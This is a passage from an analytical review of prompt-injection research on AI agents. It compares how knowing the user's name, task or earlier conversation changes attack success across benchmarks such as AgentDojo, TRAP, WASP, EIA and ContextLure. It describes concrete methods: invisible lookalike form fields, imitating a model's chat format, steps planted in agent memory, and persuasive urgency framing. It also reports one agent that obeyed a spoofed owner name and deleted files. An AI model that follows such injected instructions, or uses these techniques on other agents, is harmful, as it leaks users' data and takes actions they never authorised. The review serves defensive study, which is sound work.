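The kind of data requested affected attack success far more than the names did. All four requests in the main banking experiment used the correct names, so names can't explain the differences between them. When the attacker asked for the account balance and address without mentioning a password, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on the open-weight Llama-4. A request for the password alone sometimes worked on Llama-4 but never on the other five models, including Claude.

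Averaged over the four requests, most of the six models had an ASR of around 20%, including the open-weight Llama-3 70B. Llama-4 was the exception at 40%, so the two open-weight models differed more from each other than Llama-3 did from the commercial models.

Passwords became easier to obtain when the attacker asked for other data at the same time. With two other items in the request, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Llama-4 disclosed some passwords, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed none. Each request covered only 16 tasks, so one leak changes a rate by more than 6 percentage points and the ranking of the models isn't reliable. But the same pattern appeared in a larger test with other sensitive data, such as passport and credit card numbers.

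An attacker can use this finding without knowing anything about the individual user. They can assume that a banking customer has a balance and an address, and ask for those instead of the password.

Alizadeh and colleagues also argue that attacks work better when the user's task resembles the data theft. They wrote 32 more tasks, for a total of 48 in nine categories, and tested them on GPT-4o. Most categories had an ASR near 15%. The ASR was highest for tasks that look up account information or manage the user's profile and login, where the agent is already retrieving personal data, and lower for payments and transfers.

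The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence about passwords. The researchers did not vary likeness alone, since tasks in different categories also differ in which data the agent reads and where it encounters the injection. Tasks about past transactions, such as adding up a month's spending, don't fit the explanation well either, because they also retrieve personal data yet were among the less vulnerable.

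If likeness does matter, an attacker has a reason to learn the user's task rather than the user's name. Korgul and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they reworded web injections to fit the task, with successes on one site rising from 7 to 39.

### The names of colleagues

A name had a large effect in one experiment, but the researchers changed what the agent knew. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works with the user's files and email. The attacker knows roughly how the user's files are organised and what the user is working on. The attacker can place text in one of three channels: an email that seems to come from a colleague, a web page, or a skill file, which the agent treats as standing work instructions.

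Each case is a 64-turn conversation. In the first 45 turns, the agent handles ordinary questions and reads the user's files. It encounters the attacker's text in the next three. The user then asks for summaries, checklists and email drafts, in which the agent may include confidential values.

To measure the effect of names, Wei and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight data-theft cases from a workplace that runs computer infrastructure. Each case contained five planted secrets. The agent leaked all 40 secrets when the files identified colleagues by name. When the researchers replaced every name with a job title, such as "the incident commander", and left the attacker's content unchanged, the agent leaked 19 (47.5%).

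Wei et al. conclude that the agent treats a request as more trustworthy when the sender matches a colleague mentioned in what it has read. When the files contained only job titles, the agent had no names to compare with the sender's.

This comparison changes the agent's surroundings but keeps the attacker's knowledge and text the same. Measuring the value of knowing a colleague's name would require keeping the names in the files and changing the sender, and the researchers report no controlled test of that kind.

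They did observe, while developing the attacks, that Sonnet always rejected requests from unknown email addresses, which suggests that an attacker who can't name a colleague would do badly by email. A message purportedly from the treasurer, who was responsible for the payment in question, obtained confidential values, while one purportedly from the chief financial officer did not. The second message also made a broader request, which may partly explain the difference. Still, an attacker may need to know a colleague's role as well as their name.

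The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The secrets within one case can leak together, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 40. Sonnet's overall success rate for data theft in this benchmark was 65%, so these cases were also unusually favourable to the attacker. If the researchers chose them because the attacks had fully succeeded, a rerun would probably have shown some decline even with the names left in.

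The explanation about senders may not cover every case either. The benchmark has only about three data-theft cases per channel in each workplace, so some of the eight must have used skill files or web pages, which don't have senders as emails do. Replacing names with titles could also have affected the agent in other ways, such as by making the workplace seem less real.

Wei and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation, using eight cases from a finance workplace. Lengthening it from 10 turns to 64 raised the ASR from 50% to 77.5% on Sonnet and from 75% to 95% on GPT-5.1, another commercial model. Most of the increase came by turn 40, when the rates were 75% and 92.5%. Each percentage equals a whole number out of 40, so the researchers probably counted planted secrets here too.

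They attribute the increase to what the agent learns about the team's habits and relationships as it works. The attacker knows no more in a long conversation than in a short one, so this would again be an effect of the agent's knowledge. But the agent also has fewer opportunities to leak anything in a 10-turn conversation, which can't contain all 16 of the closing requests for documents. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

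### The cost of a wrong guess

In AgentDojo, a wrong name lowered attack success more than ten times as much as two correct names raised it. One likely reason is that a message signed "the user" contains no name for the agent to check, so adding correct names helps little, while a wrong name contradicts the system prompt and gives the agent a reason to doubt the whole message.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers some support for this. Its experiments scored how strongly a model's internal state marked an injected command as the user's own words, then checked whether the agent followed the command to send out a file. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group. A wrong name might lower that score, but the experiments did not test names.

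The drop in attack success from a wrong model name needs a slightly different explanation. AgentDojo's standard system prompt describes the agent only as an AI language model, so GPT-4o would have to recognise from its training that "Claude" is a different model. It might then treat the message as meant for another model.

An attacker who isn't sure of a name has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. If p is the probability that the guess is right, then

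expected change in ASR = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss.

Guessing a name raises the expected ASR only if p, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss), where gain is the rise in ASR from a correct name and loss is the drop from a wrong one. For the user's name in AgentDojo, this threshold is 22.6 ÷ (0.3 + 22.6), or about 99%. An attacker who is 90% sure of the name would expect an ASR of 43.8%, which is 2 points lower than if they left it out. Including the model's name wouldn't help even if the attacker were certain of it, because the correct name slightly lowered the ASR.

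Based on Alizadeh and colleagues' figures, the threshold for the user's name is only 34%, so guessing would often be worthwhile. However, that number depends on a difference of one or two successes in each direction. The AgentDojo figures come from almost ten times as many cases and are a better guide, at least for GPT-4o. In both experiments, an attacker who uses no names avoids the risk and gives up at most about 4 points.

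An attacker can't always leave the name out. An email needs a sender, and an agent may treat the sender's name as proof of who is giving the order. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a person who changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent already knew the owner, it noticed that the permanent user ID didn't match and refused. In a new channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access. In this single case, the false name worked only where the agent checked nothing else.

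A wrong name may also matter less to an agent that recognises the injection anyway. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), defenders set up decoy servers to catch attacking agents and used an injection to ask each agent which model it ran on. One version wrongly addressed the agent as Mixtral. Every agent identified the text as a prompt injection, with or without the false name. Some still replied, but none gave its real name, and a few answered "Mixtral".

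An attacker who controls a website may be able to identify which model a visiting agent uses from its behavior. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded how 14 models clicked, scrolled and typed on shopping and reference sites, and trained a program to identify the model from these traces. They scored the program with F1, which combines how often its identifications of a model are right with how many of that model's visits it catches. Scores for individual models ranged from 45.4% to 96.1%, where 100% is perfect.

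An identification program trained on one kind of browsing software did little better than chance on another, although training on both recovered much of the accuracy. The average score rose with the number of recorded events, from 0.27 after 10 to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, so an agent that reads one page and leaves may reveal very little.

Judging by AgentDojo, even an attacker who identified the model perfectly would gain little from addressing it by name. Lugoloobi and colleagues expect attackers to use the identification to choose an injection known to work on that model, and to show it only to visitors that match. They did not test such attacks, so how much this would add to an attacker's success is still unknown.

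## Web pages that refer to the user's task

Agents that browse the web read text that anyone can post, such as product reviews, comments and calendar invitations. The person who posts it seldom knows who will visit, but can often guess the visitor's task from the page. In two comparisons on copies of real websites, agents followed injections 10 to 18 percentage points more often when the injections mentioned the task. In AgentDojo, using correct names added only 2 points.

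### One click on a copied website

Korgul and colleagues ran the broader of these experiments, TRAP, on working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, the food delivery service DoorDash and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They released it in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Each of the six sites has three ordinary tasks, such as finding an event's room number, reading a new deadline from an email or listing the complaints in a restaurant's reviews.

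The attacker controls only text that an ordinary user of the site could write, such as an event's location or a review. The attacker uses this text to urge the agent to click a button or link that leads to the attacker's site. There are 35 versions of the text, none of which mentions the user's task. They pair seven principles of human persuasion (authority and scarcity, for example) with five methods that earlier work found effective on language models. Running all 35 on each of the 18 tasks gives 630 combinations per model.

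Korgul and colleagues count a single click as a success because the attacker controls everything the agent reads once it lands on the attacker's site. Requiring more steps would also make it hard to tell whether an agent had refused or was unable to finish. But the attack success rate doesn't show how often a click would lead to stolen data.

| Model | Type | Utility without attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
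| GPT-5 | commercial | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | commercial | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | commercial | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open-weight | 61% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 67% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open-weight | 22% | 17% |

The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. Open-weight models averaged 29% and commercial models 21%, but the two groups' rates overlap. Llama 4's low rate does not show that it is safe, since it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks.

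In a paired test on the email site, agents clicked buttons far more often than links. They clicked buttons in 46% of attempts with GPT-OSS-120B and Claude and 66% with Gemini, but clicked links in only 6% to 9%. An attacker can use a button without knowing anything about the user.

### Swapping general words for the user's own

To test tailoring, Korgul and colleagues rewrote the injections for one task on the calendar site and one on the food delivery site to mention what the user wanted, changing at most 20% of the text. For example, they replaced a reference to the page's content with a reference to the event. They tried both versions of all 35 injections on each model. The table gives the number of successes out of 35.

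| Model | Calendar, general | Calendar, tailored | Food delivery, general | Food delivery, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| All models (of 210) | 7 (3.3%) | 39 (18.6%) | 14 (6.7%) | 35 (16.7%) |

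Tailoring raised the attack success rate by 15.2 percentage points on the calendar site and 10.0 on the food delivery site. Much of the increase came from a few models. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 12 of the 32 extra successes on the calendar site, but had one fewer success with tailoring on the food delivery site. Gemini accounted for 11 of the 21 extra successes on the food delivery site. Across both sites, the open-weight models went from 17 successes to 49 and the commercial ones from 4 to 25, each out of 210. GPT-5 went from one success to two, which is too small a change to show whether tailoring works on it.

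Korgul and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that the result may not hold for injections in general. Chance in individual runs can hardly explain a rise from 7 to 39 successes. But all 420 pairs of attempts come from two tasks, and a third task might have shown a much larger effect or none. Changes of one or two successes mean little, because Gemini gave opposite results in two runs of the same calendar injection.

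The starting rates are also puzzling. Korgul and colleagues describe these as the two most vulnerable tasks in the benchmark, yet the general injections succeeded in only 3.3% and 6.7% of attempts on them, compared with an average of 25% across all tasks. The most vulnerable tasks can't fall below the average under the same conditions, so the conditions must have differed. This test may have used links, which had similarly low success rates on the email site. The "nearly six times" increase starts from a very low rate, so the test doesn't show how much tailoring would add to an injection that already works a quarter of the time.

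The agents' recorded reasoning gives some idea of why tailoring might help. In one run of the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 mistook the attacker's button for the control that would reveal the rest of an email. In another, Claude concluded that it had to accept some terms before it could read a restaurant's reviews. Both agents treated the click as a step towards the information the user had asked for, and an injection that names this information makes the step look more necessary. However, on a related task, Claude found a friendlier version of the text suspicious and reported it to the user. These examples come from general injections, so they can only suggest what the tailored wording changed.

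Whether the test measures knowledge of the user is less clear, since an attacker can guess this task from the event page itself. The tailored wording fits both the task and the page, so the test can't show which of the two made the difference. Separating them would have required a version that fits the page but not the task, such as one that mentions the guest list to an agent looking for the room number.

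Knowing the task might also help an attacker decide where to put the text. On the LinkedIn copy, Korgul and colleagues placed injections in four parts of the site and varied whether the user told the agent to check a profile's "About" section. With that instruction, the success rate of injections in the "About" section rose by 3 points on GPT-OSS-120B, 6 on DeepSeek-R1 and 10 on Llama 4. In the other three places, it fell or stayed at zero. The attacker's text was the same throughout, so the gain came from placing it where the user had sent the agent.

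### The same injection with and without the task

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests task knowledge more closely, using copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The attacker can post an issue or a comment but can't alter the rest of the page. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project and giving an outsider access to it.

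The two versions of the injection are nearly identical. Both tell the agent that it must first visit another page and do something there, but one names the user's exact request while the other refers only to the agent's task. Each version covers 84 cases. The researchers measured how often the agent began to follow the injection and how often it completed the attacker's goal. A language model judged the first measure from the agent's reasoning and actions.

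| Model | Diverted, general | Diverted, task named | Goal completed, general | Goal completed, task named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 22.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 32.1% | 50.0% | 0% | 3.6% |

Naming the user's task on the web page diverted the agent more often, by 15.5 percentage points on GPT-4o and 17.9 on Claude, even though both models' system prompts warned against obeying instructions on web pages. Agents rarely completed the attacker's goals whether or not the page named the task, and the number completed differed by three on Claude and not at all on GPT-4o. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" and attribute it to the agents' limited skill, because diverted agents often clicked the wrong thing or drifted back to the user's task.

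This comparison isolates task knowledge better than TRAP does, because an attacker can't infer the exact request from the page. A visitor to a Reddit post might want to upvote it, reply to it or summarise it. This also makes the attack harder to carry out, since a public post reaches many agents with different tasks but can refer to only one task.

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two versions of the injection on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model more capable than the agents in WASP. It also simplified the pages where the agent would carry out the attacker's goal, so that an agent that followed the injection would not fail for lack of skill. In the GitLab tasks, the agent had to move through 6, 8 or 10 pages to find an answer. On the longest tasks, it completed the attacker's goal in 58.33% of attempts when the injection named the user's task and 33.33% when it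 did not. On the medium and short tasks, the gap was about 4 percentage points.

Each rate is based on 24 attempts, so the gap is six successes on the longest tasks and one on each of the others. Even the largest gap could be due to chance. If the result holds up in a larger test, it would show that task knowledge can affect completed attacks as well as first steps.

### Results on newer agents

Injections of this kind rarely work on recent commercial models when the attacker writes them once and leaves them unchanged. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested ten templates based on TRAP's techniques on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded. The paper gives three reasons as most plausible: newer models have improved, its eight form-based websites differ from TRAP's, and it did not separately test buttons, which had worked best in TRAP. The result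 therefore can't be treated as a rerun of TRAP on newer models.

Low success rates for fixed text can understate how often an attacker who revises it would succeed, though. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven recent agents on 1,024 tasks, and the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts per task and could revise the text after seeing how the agent responded, the success rate rose to 30.66% on Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% on GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% on the other five.

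Some of this increase comes from the number of attempts alone. If each attempt on GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of success, 64 attempts would succeed at least once on about 27% of tasks. The rest of the increase, from 27% to 65%, probably reflects what the attacker learned from the agent's responses, which is knowledge about the agent rather than its user. It is still unknown how much mentioning the user's task increases attack success on models of this generation, since neither test measures this.

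### Steps planted in the agent's memory

An attacker who can access an agent's memory is in a stronger position than one who posts a comment. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's software stores a record of the task, the steps so far and sometimes a plan, and passes it to the model with each call. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an attacker adds steps to this record.

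The paper describes its attacker as restricted because it can't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. But a stranger can't normally write to this record. The attacker would need access through something like poorly protected files on the user's device, a cloud service that stores the record or a compromised browser extension. Anyone with that access can probably also read the record, and so learn the task without guessing. In one of the two benchmarks, a language model wrote the injections after reading the agent's current record.

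The researchers attacked two open-source browsing agents, both running on the commercial model GPT-4o. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into steps and compares progress with the plan after each one. Browser-use has no separate planner and decides on one step at a time. The planted steps came in three forms:

- An unrelated injection adds the attacker's step with no link to the task, such as sending out the user's address during a search for a recipe.
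- A task-aligned injection presents the attacker's step as something relevant to the task.
- A context-chained injection adds intermediate steps that lead from the task to the disclosure. The recipe search might lead to nearby restaurants, then to the user's address to find the closest one, and finally to the attacker's site.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent sent private data to the attacker. The first row comes from a benchmark of invented tasks and the second from 45 tasks on real websites, where the attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address.

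| Agent | Unrelated | Task-aligned | Context-chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, invented tasks | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |
| Browser-use, real websites | 19% | 31% | 63% |

On the real websites, Agent-E disclosed the data in 20.6% of attempts with task-aligned steps and 46% with a chain.

Task-aligned and chained injections rely on the same knowledge of the task but differ in how the attacker uses it. On Agent-E's invented tasks, relating the steps to the task added 35.6 points, and the chain added another 17.7. On Browser-use, relating the steps to the task added 12 points, while the chain added 32. An attacker who works out why the task would require the private data may therefore gain much more from knowing the task than one who only mentions it.

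However, a chain also adds steps to the plan, and the longer text may itself have had an effect. Testing an equally long chain unrelated to the task would have settled this, but Patlan and colleagues report only the three forms.

Agent-E carried out none of the unrelated steps, probably because its planner can compare each planted step with the user's request and reject one that doesn't belong. Browser-use makes no such comparison and carried out some of them. These results resemble those of Mo and colleagues' tests of malicious tools, where knowing the field helped the attacker most against models that usually ignored an all-purpose tool.

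Patlan and colleagues also offer an explanation based on meaning. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the injections were to the user's task and to the attacker's goal. The chained injections were fairly close to both, while the unrelated ones were far from the task. This is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the chains to connect the task to the goal and would expect them to fall in between. The published comparison also covers only the first fifth of the tasks.

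The value of a link to the task also depended on what the attacker wanted. The invented tasks included three other goals for Agent-E:

| Attacker's goal | Unrelated | Task-aligned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 0% | 18.7% | 18.7 |
| A particular opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | 24.0 |

For the remaining goal, promoting a product, task-aligned steps succeeded in 78.7% of attempts. Opinions were easy to change even without a link to the task, perhaps because the agent has no correct answer to check them against. Of the four goals, the researchers also tried a chain only for private data, the only one they thought needed it.

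These rates are less precise than 75 attempts per goal would suggest, because the attempts are five runs each of only 15 cases. The 35.6% rate can't come from 75 attempts but matches 16 out of 45, so the privacy test may have been smaller than the others. On the real websites, the 12-point gain from task-aligned steps on Browser-use is about five tasks out of 45. The gains from chains are more convincing because they are larger and appear on both agents.

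The study also compared planted memory with injections on web pages. Without defences, either attack made both agents leak the private data in more than 80% of cases. On Agent-E, marking web content as data and adding safety rules to the system prompt sharply reduced the success of web injections, even when the attacker placed one in every page the agent retrieved. A single set of steps planted in memory still succeeded in 46% of cases.

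Those defences target text that arrives from outside, whereas a planted step appears in a record that the agent treats as its own. Memory access therefore gave the attacker an advantage beyond knowledge of the task. The two effects can't be fully separated, because the chain that reached 46% was itself built from the task. With only task-aligned steps, the rate was less than half as high, so the wording still mattered when the attacker had access to memory. All of these results are for GPT-4o, with no open-weight model for comparison.

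### Fitting the page without knowing the task

An injection can also seem relevant to the user's task even when the attacker doesn't know the task. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested text that posed as a helpful note or an extra step for a better result, which would suit almost any task. The paper reports success rates of 80% to 100% on browsing agents, including OpenAI's Operator. It calls these injections "task-aligned", but they are mostly untargeted in the sense used here. The rates alone don't show how much the helpful framing added.

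The Environmental Injection Attack, described in *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025), goes further by matching the structure of the page. The attacker doesn't know the user's task or what the agent has done so far, but can change the website's code, for example through a compromised software library. The attacker adds an invisible field that resembles a real one, and the agent types the user's details into it. *EIA* tested this on 177 steps from realistic web tasks that involved personal data. The most successful version obtained a specific piece of personal data in 70% of attempts on GPT-4V, a commercial model. The highest rates on two open-weight models were 49% for Llava-Qwen-72B and 16% for Llava-Mistral-7B. Even without an attack, Llava-Mistral-7B chose the right action in only 10% of steps.

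The attack worked much better when it fit the page. A copy of the real field succeeded in 70% of attempts when it appeared just above the original in the page's code, 25% when it appeared just below, and 4% at the very bottom of the page. The attacker didn't need to know the user, because a form that asks for an email address already shows that the agent is about to type one. A warning in the system prompt barely changed the rates, and the agent usually continued the user's task after the leak.

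The page helped the attacker much less when the target was the user's whole request, which contains details that no single field asks for. Invisible injected text never obtained it. Liao and colleagues also tested faintly visible text, which appeared in the screenshots the agent uses to plan its next action. This raised the best success rate on GPT-4V to 16%, while the open-weight models still disclosed nothing. Even at that rate, a website could learn the exact task of some visitors and use it to write the next injection.

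## Using what the user said earlier

An attacker who has read a user's earlier conversation with an agent may learn what the user wants, who they deal with and what has gone wrong, instead of having to guess from a web page. Han and colleagues used ContextLure, an attack from November 2026, to test how much this helps. It succeeded far more often than a standard injection, but most of the improvement seems to come from persuasive wording that needs no knowledge of the user.

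### An attacker who can read but not write

The attacker's goal in ContextLure, such as a transfer to a certain account, is fixed before they read anything. They can see part of a harmless conversation between the user and the agent, perhaps through a malicious plugin, but can't change it. Later they place a single message in a tool response, web page or email. They get one attempt per case, so they can't revise the message after seeing how the agent reacts.

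This attacker is weaker than the one Patlan and colleagues studied, who could write in the agent's own record, but the attacker's message can refer to something true. If a transfer really did fail, a message that mentions the failure matches the agent's context. The failure still doesn't authorise a payment to a new account. Han and colleagues stress this difference between knowing where information came from and having permission to act on it.

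To create the conversations, the researchers selected dialogues that ended with something unresolved from public collections of customer service and other task dialogues. They used a language model to turn each dialogue into a five-message exchange. They did not give the model the attacker's goal or the benchmark's tasks, so the conversations were not tailored to the attack.

The attacker's software then looks for usable facts, which the paper calls evidence, of six kinds:

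| Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Events | something that happened, or a date or deadline |
| Resources | a resource or a condition that limits the work |
| Preferences | a priority, choice or constraint that the user has stated |
| Relationships | a person or organisation and its role in the task |
| Task status | progress, a failed attempt or a pending action |
| Goals | the outcome the user wants |

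The software selects one fact and writes the message in one of four ways. The low-impact version adds no pressure and serves as the baseline. The strategic version presents the requested action as important, and the time-sensitive version uses the fact to urge prompt action. The critical version claims the action is needed to prevent some consequence, meet a responsibility or fix a problem.

### Results against the plain attack

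Han and colleagues ran ContextLure on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another 2024 benchmark, which divides attacker goals into direct harm and data theft. The table compares ContextLure's ASR with the ASRs of each benchmark's own plain attack and ChatInject, which uses no knowledge of the user.

| Tasks | Plain attack | ChatInject | ContextLure | ContextLure minus plain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
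| AgentDojo, overall | 20.3% | 32.3% | 33.8% | 13.5 |
| Office work | 12.1% | 20.5% | 21.1% | 9.0 |
| Banking | 52.3% | 70.9% | 74.7% | 22.4 |
| Travel | 20.0% | 36.0% | 37.5% | 17.5 |
| Slack | 20.6% | 37.8% | 40.8% | 20.2 |
| InjecAgent, overall | 40.8% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 46.5 |
| Direct harm | 34.1% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 46.9 |
| Data theft | 47.0% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 46.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher ASR for AgentDojo, 67.4%, which appears to be a mistake. For ContextLure on AgentDojo, the main results table lists 67.4% as the utility under attack and 33.8% as the overall ASR. The agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 16.3% of cases.

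The figures for completing both the user's task and the attacker's contain another error. On the Slack tasks, the agent reportedly completed both in 47.4% of cases but the attacker's in only 40.8%, which is impossible. The overall increase in completing both, from 5.2% with the plain attack to 16.3% with ContextLure, is therefore only approximate. The rate rose clearly on banking tasks, from 16.2% to 51.7%, and on travel tasks, from 2.7% to 19.2%.

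The overall AgentDojo figures are also for a single victim model, Qwen3.5-27B. Results for two others show a similar pattern:

| Victim model | Plain attack | ChatInject | ContextLure | ContextLure minus plain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20.3% | 32.3% | 33.8% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.9% | 37.4% | 41.1% | 17.2 |

GLM-5.1 was the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 11.2% under ContextLure. None of the six victim models is a commercial model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results can't show whether those companies' models react the same way.

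### An attack that needs no knowledge of the user

ChatInject comes within 1.5 points of ContextLure on both benchmarks, a gap that could be due to chance. ContextLure's 87.3% on InjecAgent came from its most successful framing, the critical one. Its time-sensitive framing reached 85.8%, the same as ChatInject.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) assumes an attacker who sees neither the user's request nor the agent's internal instructions. The attack imitates the format that separates the user's words from tool results, so the model may treat text from a web page or email as if it came from the user or the developer. A longer version adds an invented conversation in which the user appears to approve the action.

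The attacker does benefit from knowing which model the agent uses, because each model family has its own format. In the paper's AgentDojo tests on six models with published formats, a plain injection succeeded in about 5% of cases on average. Imitating the model's own format raised this to 32%, while imitating another model's format gave only about 9%. On GPT-4o, whose format is secret, copying the format of an open-weight model from the same developer raised the success rate from 6.4% to 40.1%. The same approach raised it only from 8.2% to 10.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

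In AgentDojo, addressing the model by its correct name did not help the attacker. Knowing the model well enough to imitate its input format is evidently much more useful. An attacker might therefore want to identify a visiting agent's model from its behaviour, as Lugoloobi and colleagues do, although an attacker can also include several formats in one injection.

### What the conversation adds and what the framing adds

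The gap between ContextLure and the plain attack doesn't measure the value of knowing the conversation, because ContextLure changes the framing too. A separate AgentDojo experiment by Han and colleagues varies the two independently:

| Attack message | No persuasive framing | Persuasive framing | Added by framing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses nothing from the conversation | 24.6% | 38.0% | 13.4 |
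| Uses a fact from the conversation | 29.5% | 44.6% | 15.1 |
| Added by the conversation, in points | 4.9 | 6.6 | |

Knowing the conversation raised the ASR by 4.9 points for unframed messages and 6.6 for framed ones, or about 6 on average. Framing raised it by about 14. Together they raised it by 20 points, so roughly 70% of the increase came from framing, which an attacker can do without knowing the user. The combined effect was only 1.7 points more than the sum of the separate effects, so adding a true fact from the conversation did little to make the framing more effective.

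If the same proportions held in the main AgentDojo comparison, the conversation would account for about 4 of the 13.5 points gained over the plain attack. This estimate is rough because the four-way comparison must have used a different model or different conditions. Han and colleagues don't name its victim model, which completed only 14% to 26% of the user's tasks without a defence, far less than in the main comparison.

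They don't give the number of cases either. If the cases are independent, each message type would need roughly 400 to 600 of them to make chance an unlikely explanation for a gain of 5 to 7 points. About 90 would be enough for the framing effect. The evidence for framing is therefore stronger than the evidence that the conversation helps.

Another of their experiments also suggests that framing matters. In 272 cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every message included a fact from the conversation, and only the framing varied.

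| Kind of evidence | Cases | Low-impact | Critical | Time-sensitive | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 138 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 40.6% | 45.7% |
| Events | 43 | 11.6% | 39.5% | 41.9% | 46.5% |
| Task status | 39 | 28.2% | 56.4% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| Resources | 21 | 38.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Preferences | 16 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Relationships | 15 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |

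Across all 272 cases, the low-impact messages succeeded 19% of the time and the framed ones 43% to 48%, depending on the framing. The plain benchmark attack succeeded 23.9% of the time on the same model, although on a different set of cases. These results therefore provide no evidence that mentioning the conversation helped without framing.

Some facts may still be more useful than others. Without framing, messages that mentioned a relationship or a resource worked in 14 of 36 cases, compared with 25 of 181 for those that mentioned an event or a goal. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference, but conversations that contain such facts may differ in other ways. The highest rate in the table, 73.3% for relationships, comes from 11 successes in 15 cases, which is too few to estimate reliably how often such a message would work elsewhere.

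The best framing also varied by model. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, time-sensitive messages about events in the task succeeded in 84.0% of cases, compared with 16.8% without framing. The same combination succeeded in 44.2% of cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, close to the rate for the other framed messages. In a further AgentDojo test with 74 cases, the time-sensitive version succeeded in 20 cases where the reference message failed, but failed in 9 where the reference message succeeded. For the strategic and critical versions, gains and losses were about equal. An attacker with one attempt would have trouble choosing a version.

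One likely reason the conversation helped only slightly is that it wasn't deliberately linked to what the agent was doing when it encountered the attack. In WASP, attacks that named the user's current request diverted agents more often, and Patlan and colleagues got their largest gains from steps that gave the agent a reason, within the task, to disclose the data. A fact from an unrelated customer service exchange offers no such reason. An attacker who had read a conversation about the current task might do considerably better, but the experiments with ContextLure didn't test this.

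The conversations are also short and artificial. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated text doesn't capture how people talk to agents or the information an agent accumulates over months. Real conversations may contain more useful facts, but also more irrelevant ones to search through.

### Five defences

Han and colleagues repeated the four-way comparison with five defences. The PI detector is a small model that checks tool results for injections, and Lakera Guard is a commercial product for the same purpose. The other three change the text the agent receives. One adds a warning about injected instructions, one marks tool results as data, and one repeats the user's request. The table shows the ASR.

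| Defence | Plain message | Conversation only | Framing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 44.6% |
| PI detector | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Lakera Guard | 3.1% | 8.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| Warning | 5.8% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 19.4% |
| Marking tool results as data | 5.2% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 2.3% | 13.3% | 23.6% | 21.6% |

All five defenses reduced the success of every kind of message, but testing them only on plain messages would make most of them look much more effective than they are. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, repeating the user's request stopped 91% of the plain ones but only 52% of those that used both the conversation and framing.

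With a defence in place, mentioning the conversation raised the success of unframed messages by up to 11 points. It helped persuasively framed messages less, and with either Lakera Guard or the repeated request, those that mentioned it did slightly worse than those that didn't. Differences of about 2 points could easily be chance, but these results give little reason to think that knowing the conversation reliably helps an attacker get past a defence.

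The PI detector was the most effective, and the agent completed more of the user's tasks with it than without it (28.2% against 18.5% when the attack used both methods). Chang, Jun and Lee got worse results with the same detector. It often flagged harmless material and then removed the whole tool result, which left the agent with nothing to work with and sharply reduced utility.

Han and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having the software check the details of a payment or disclosure before it happens. The software would compare them with the user's task and a separate record of what the user has permitted, and ask for confirmation if that permission is missing. This check wouldn't depend on whether the message is convincing or its facts are true.

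### Extracting other users' requests from shared memory

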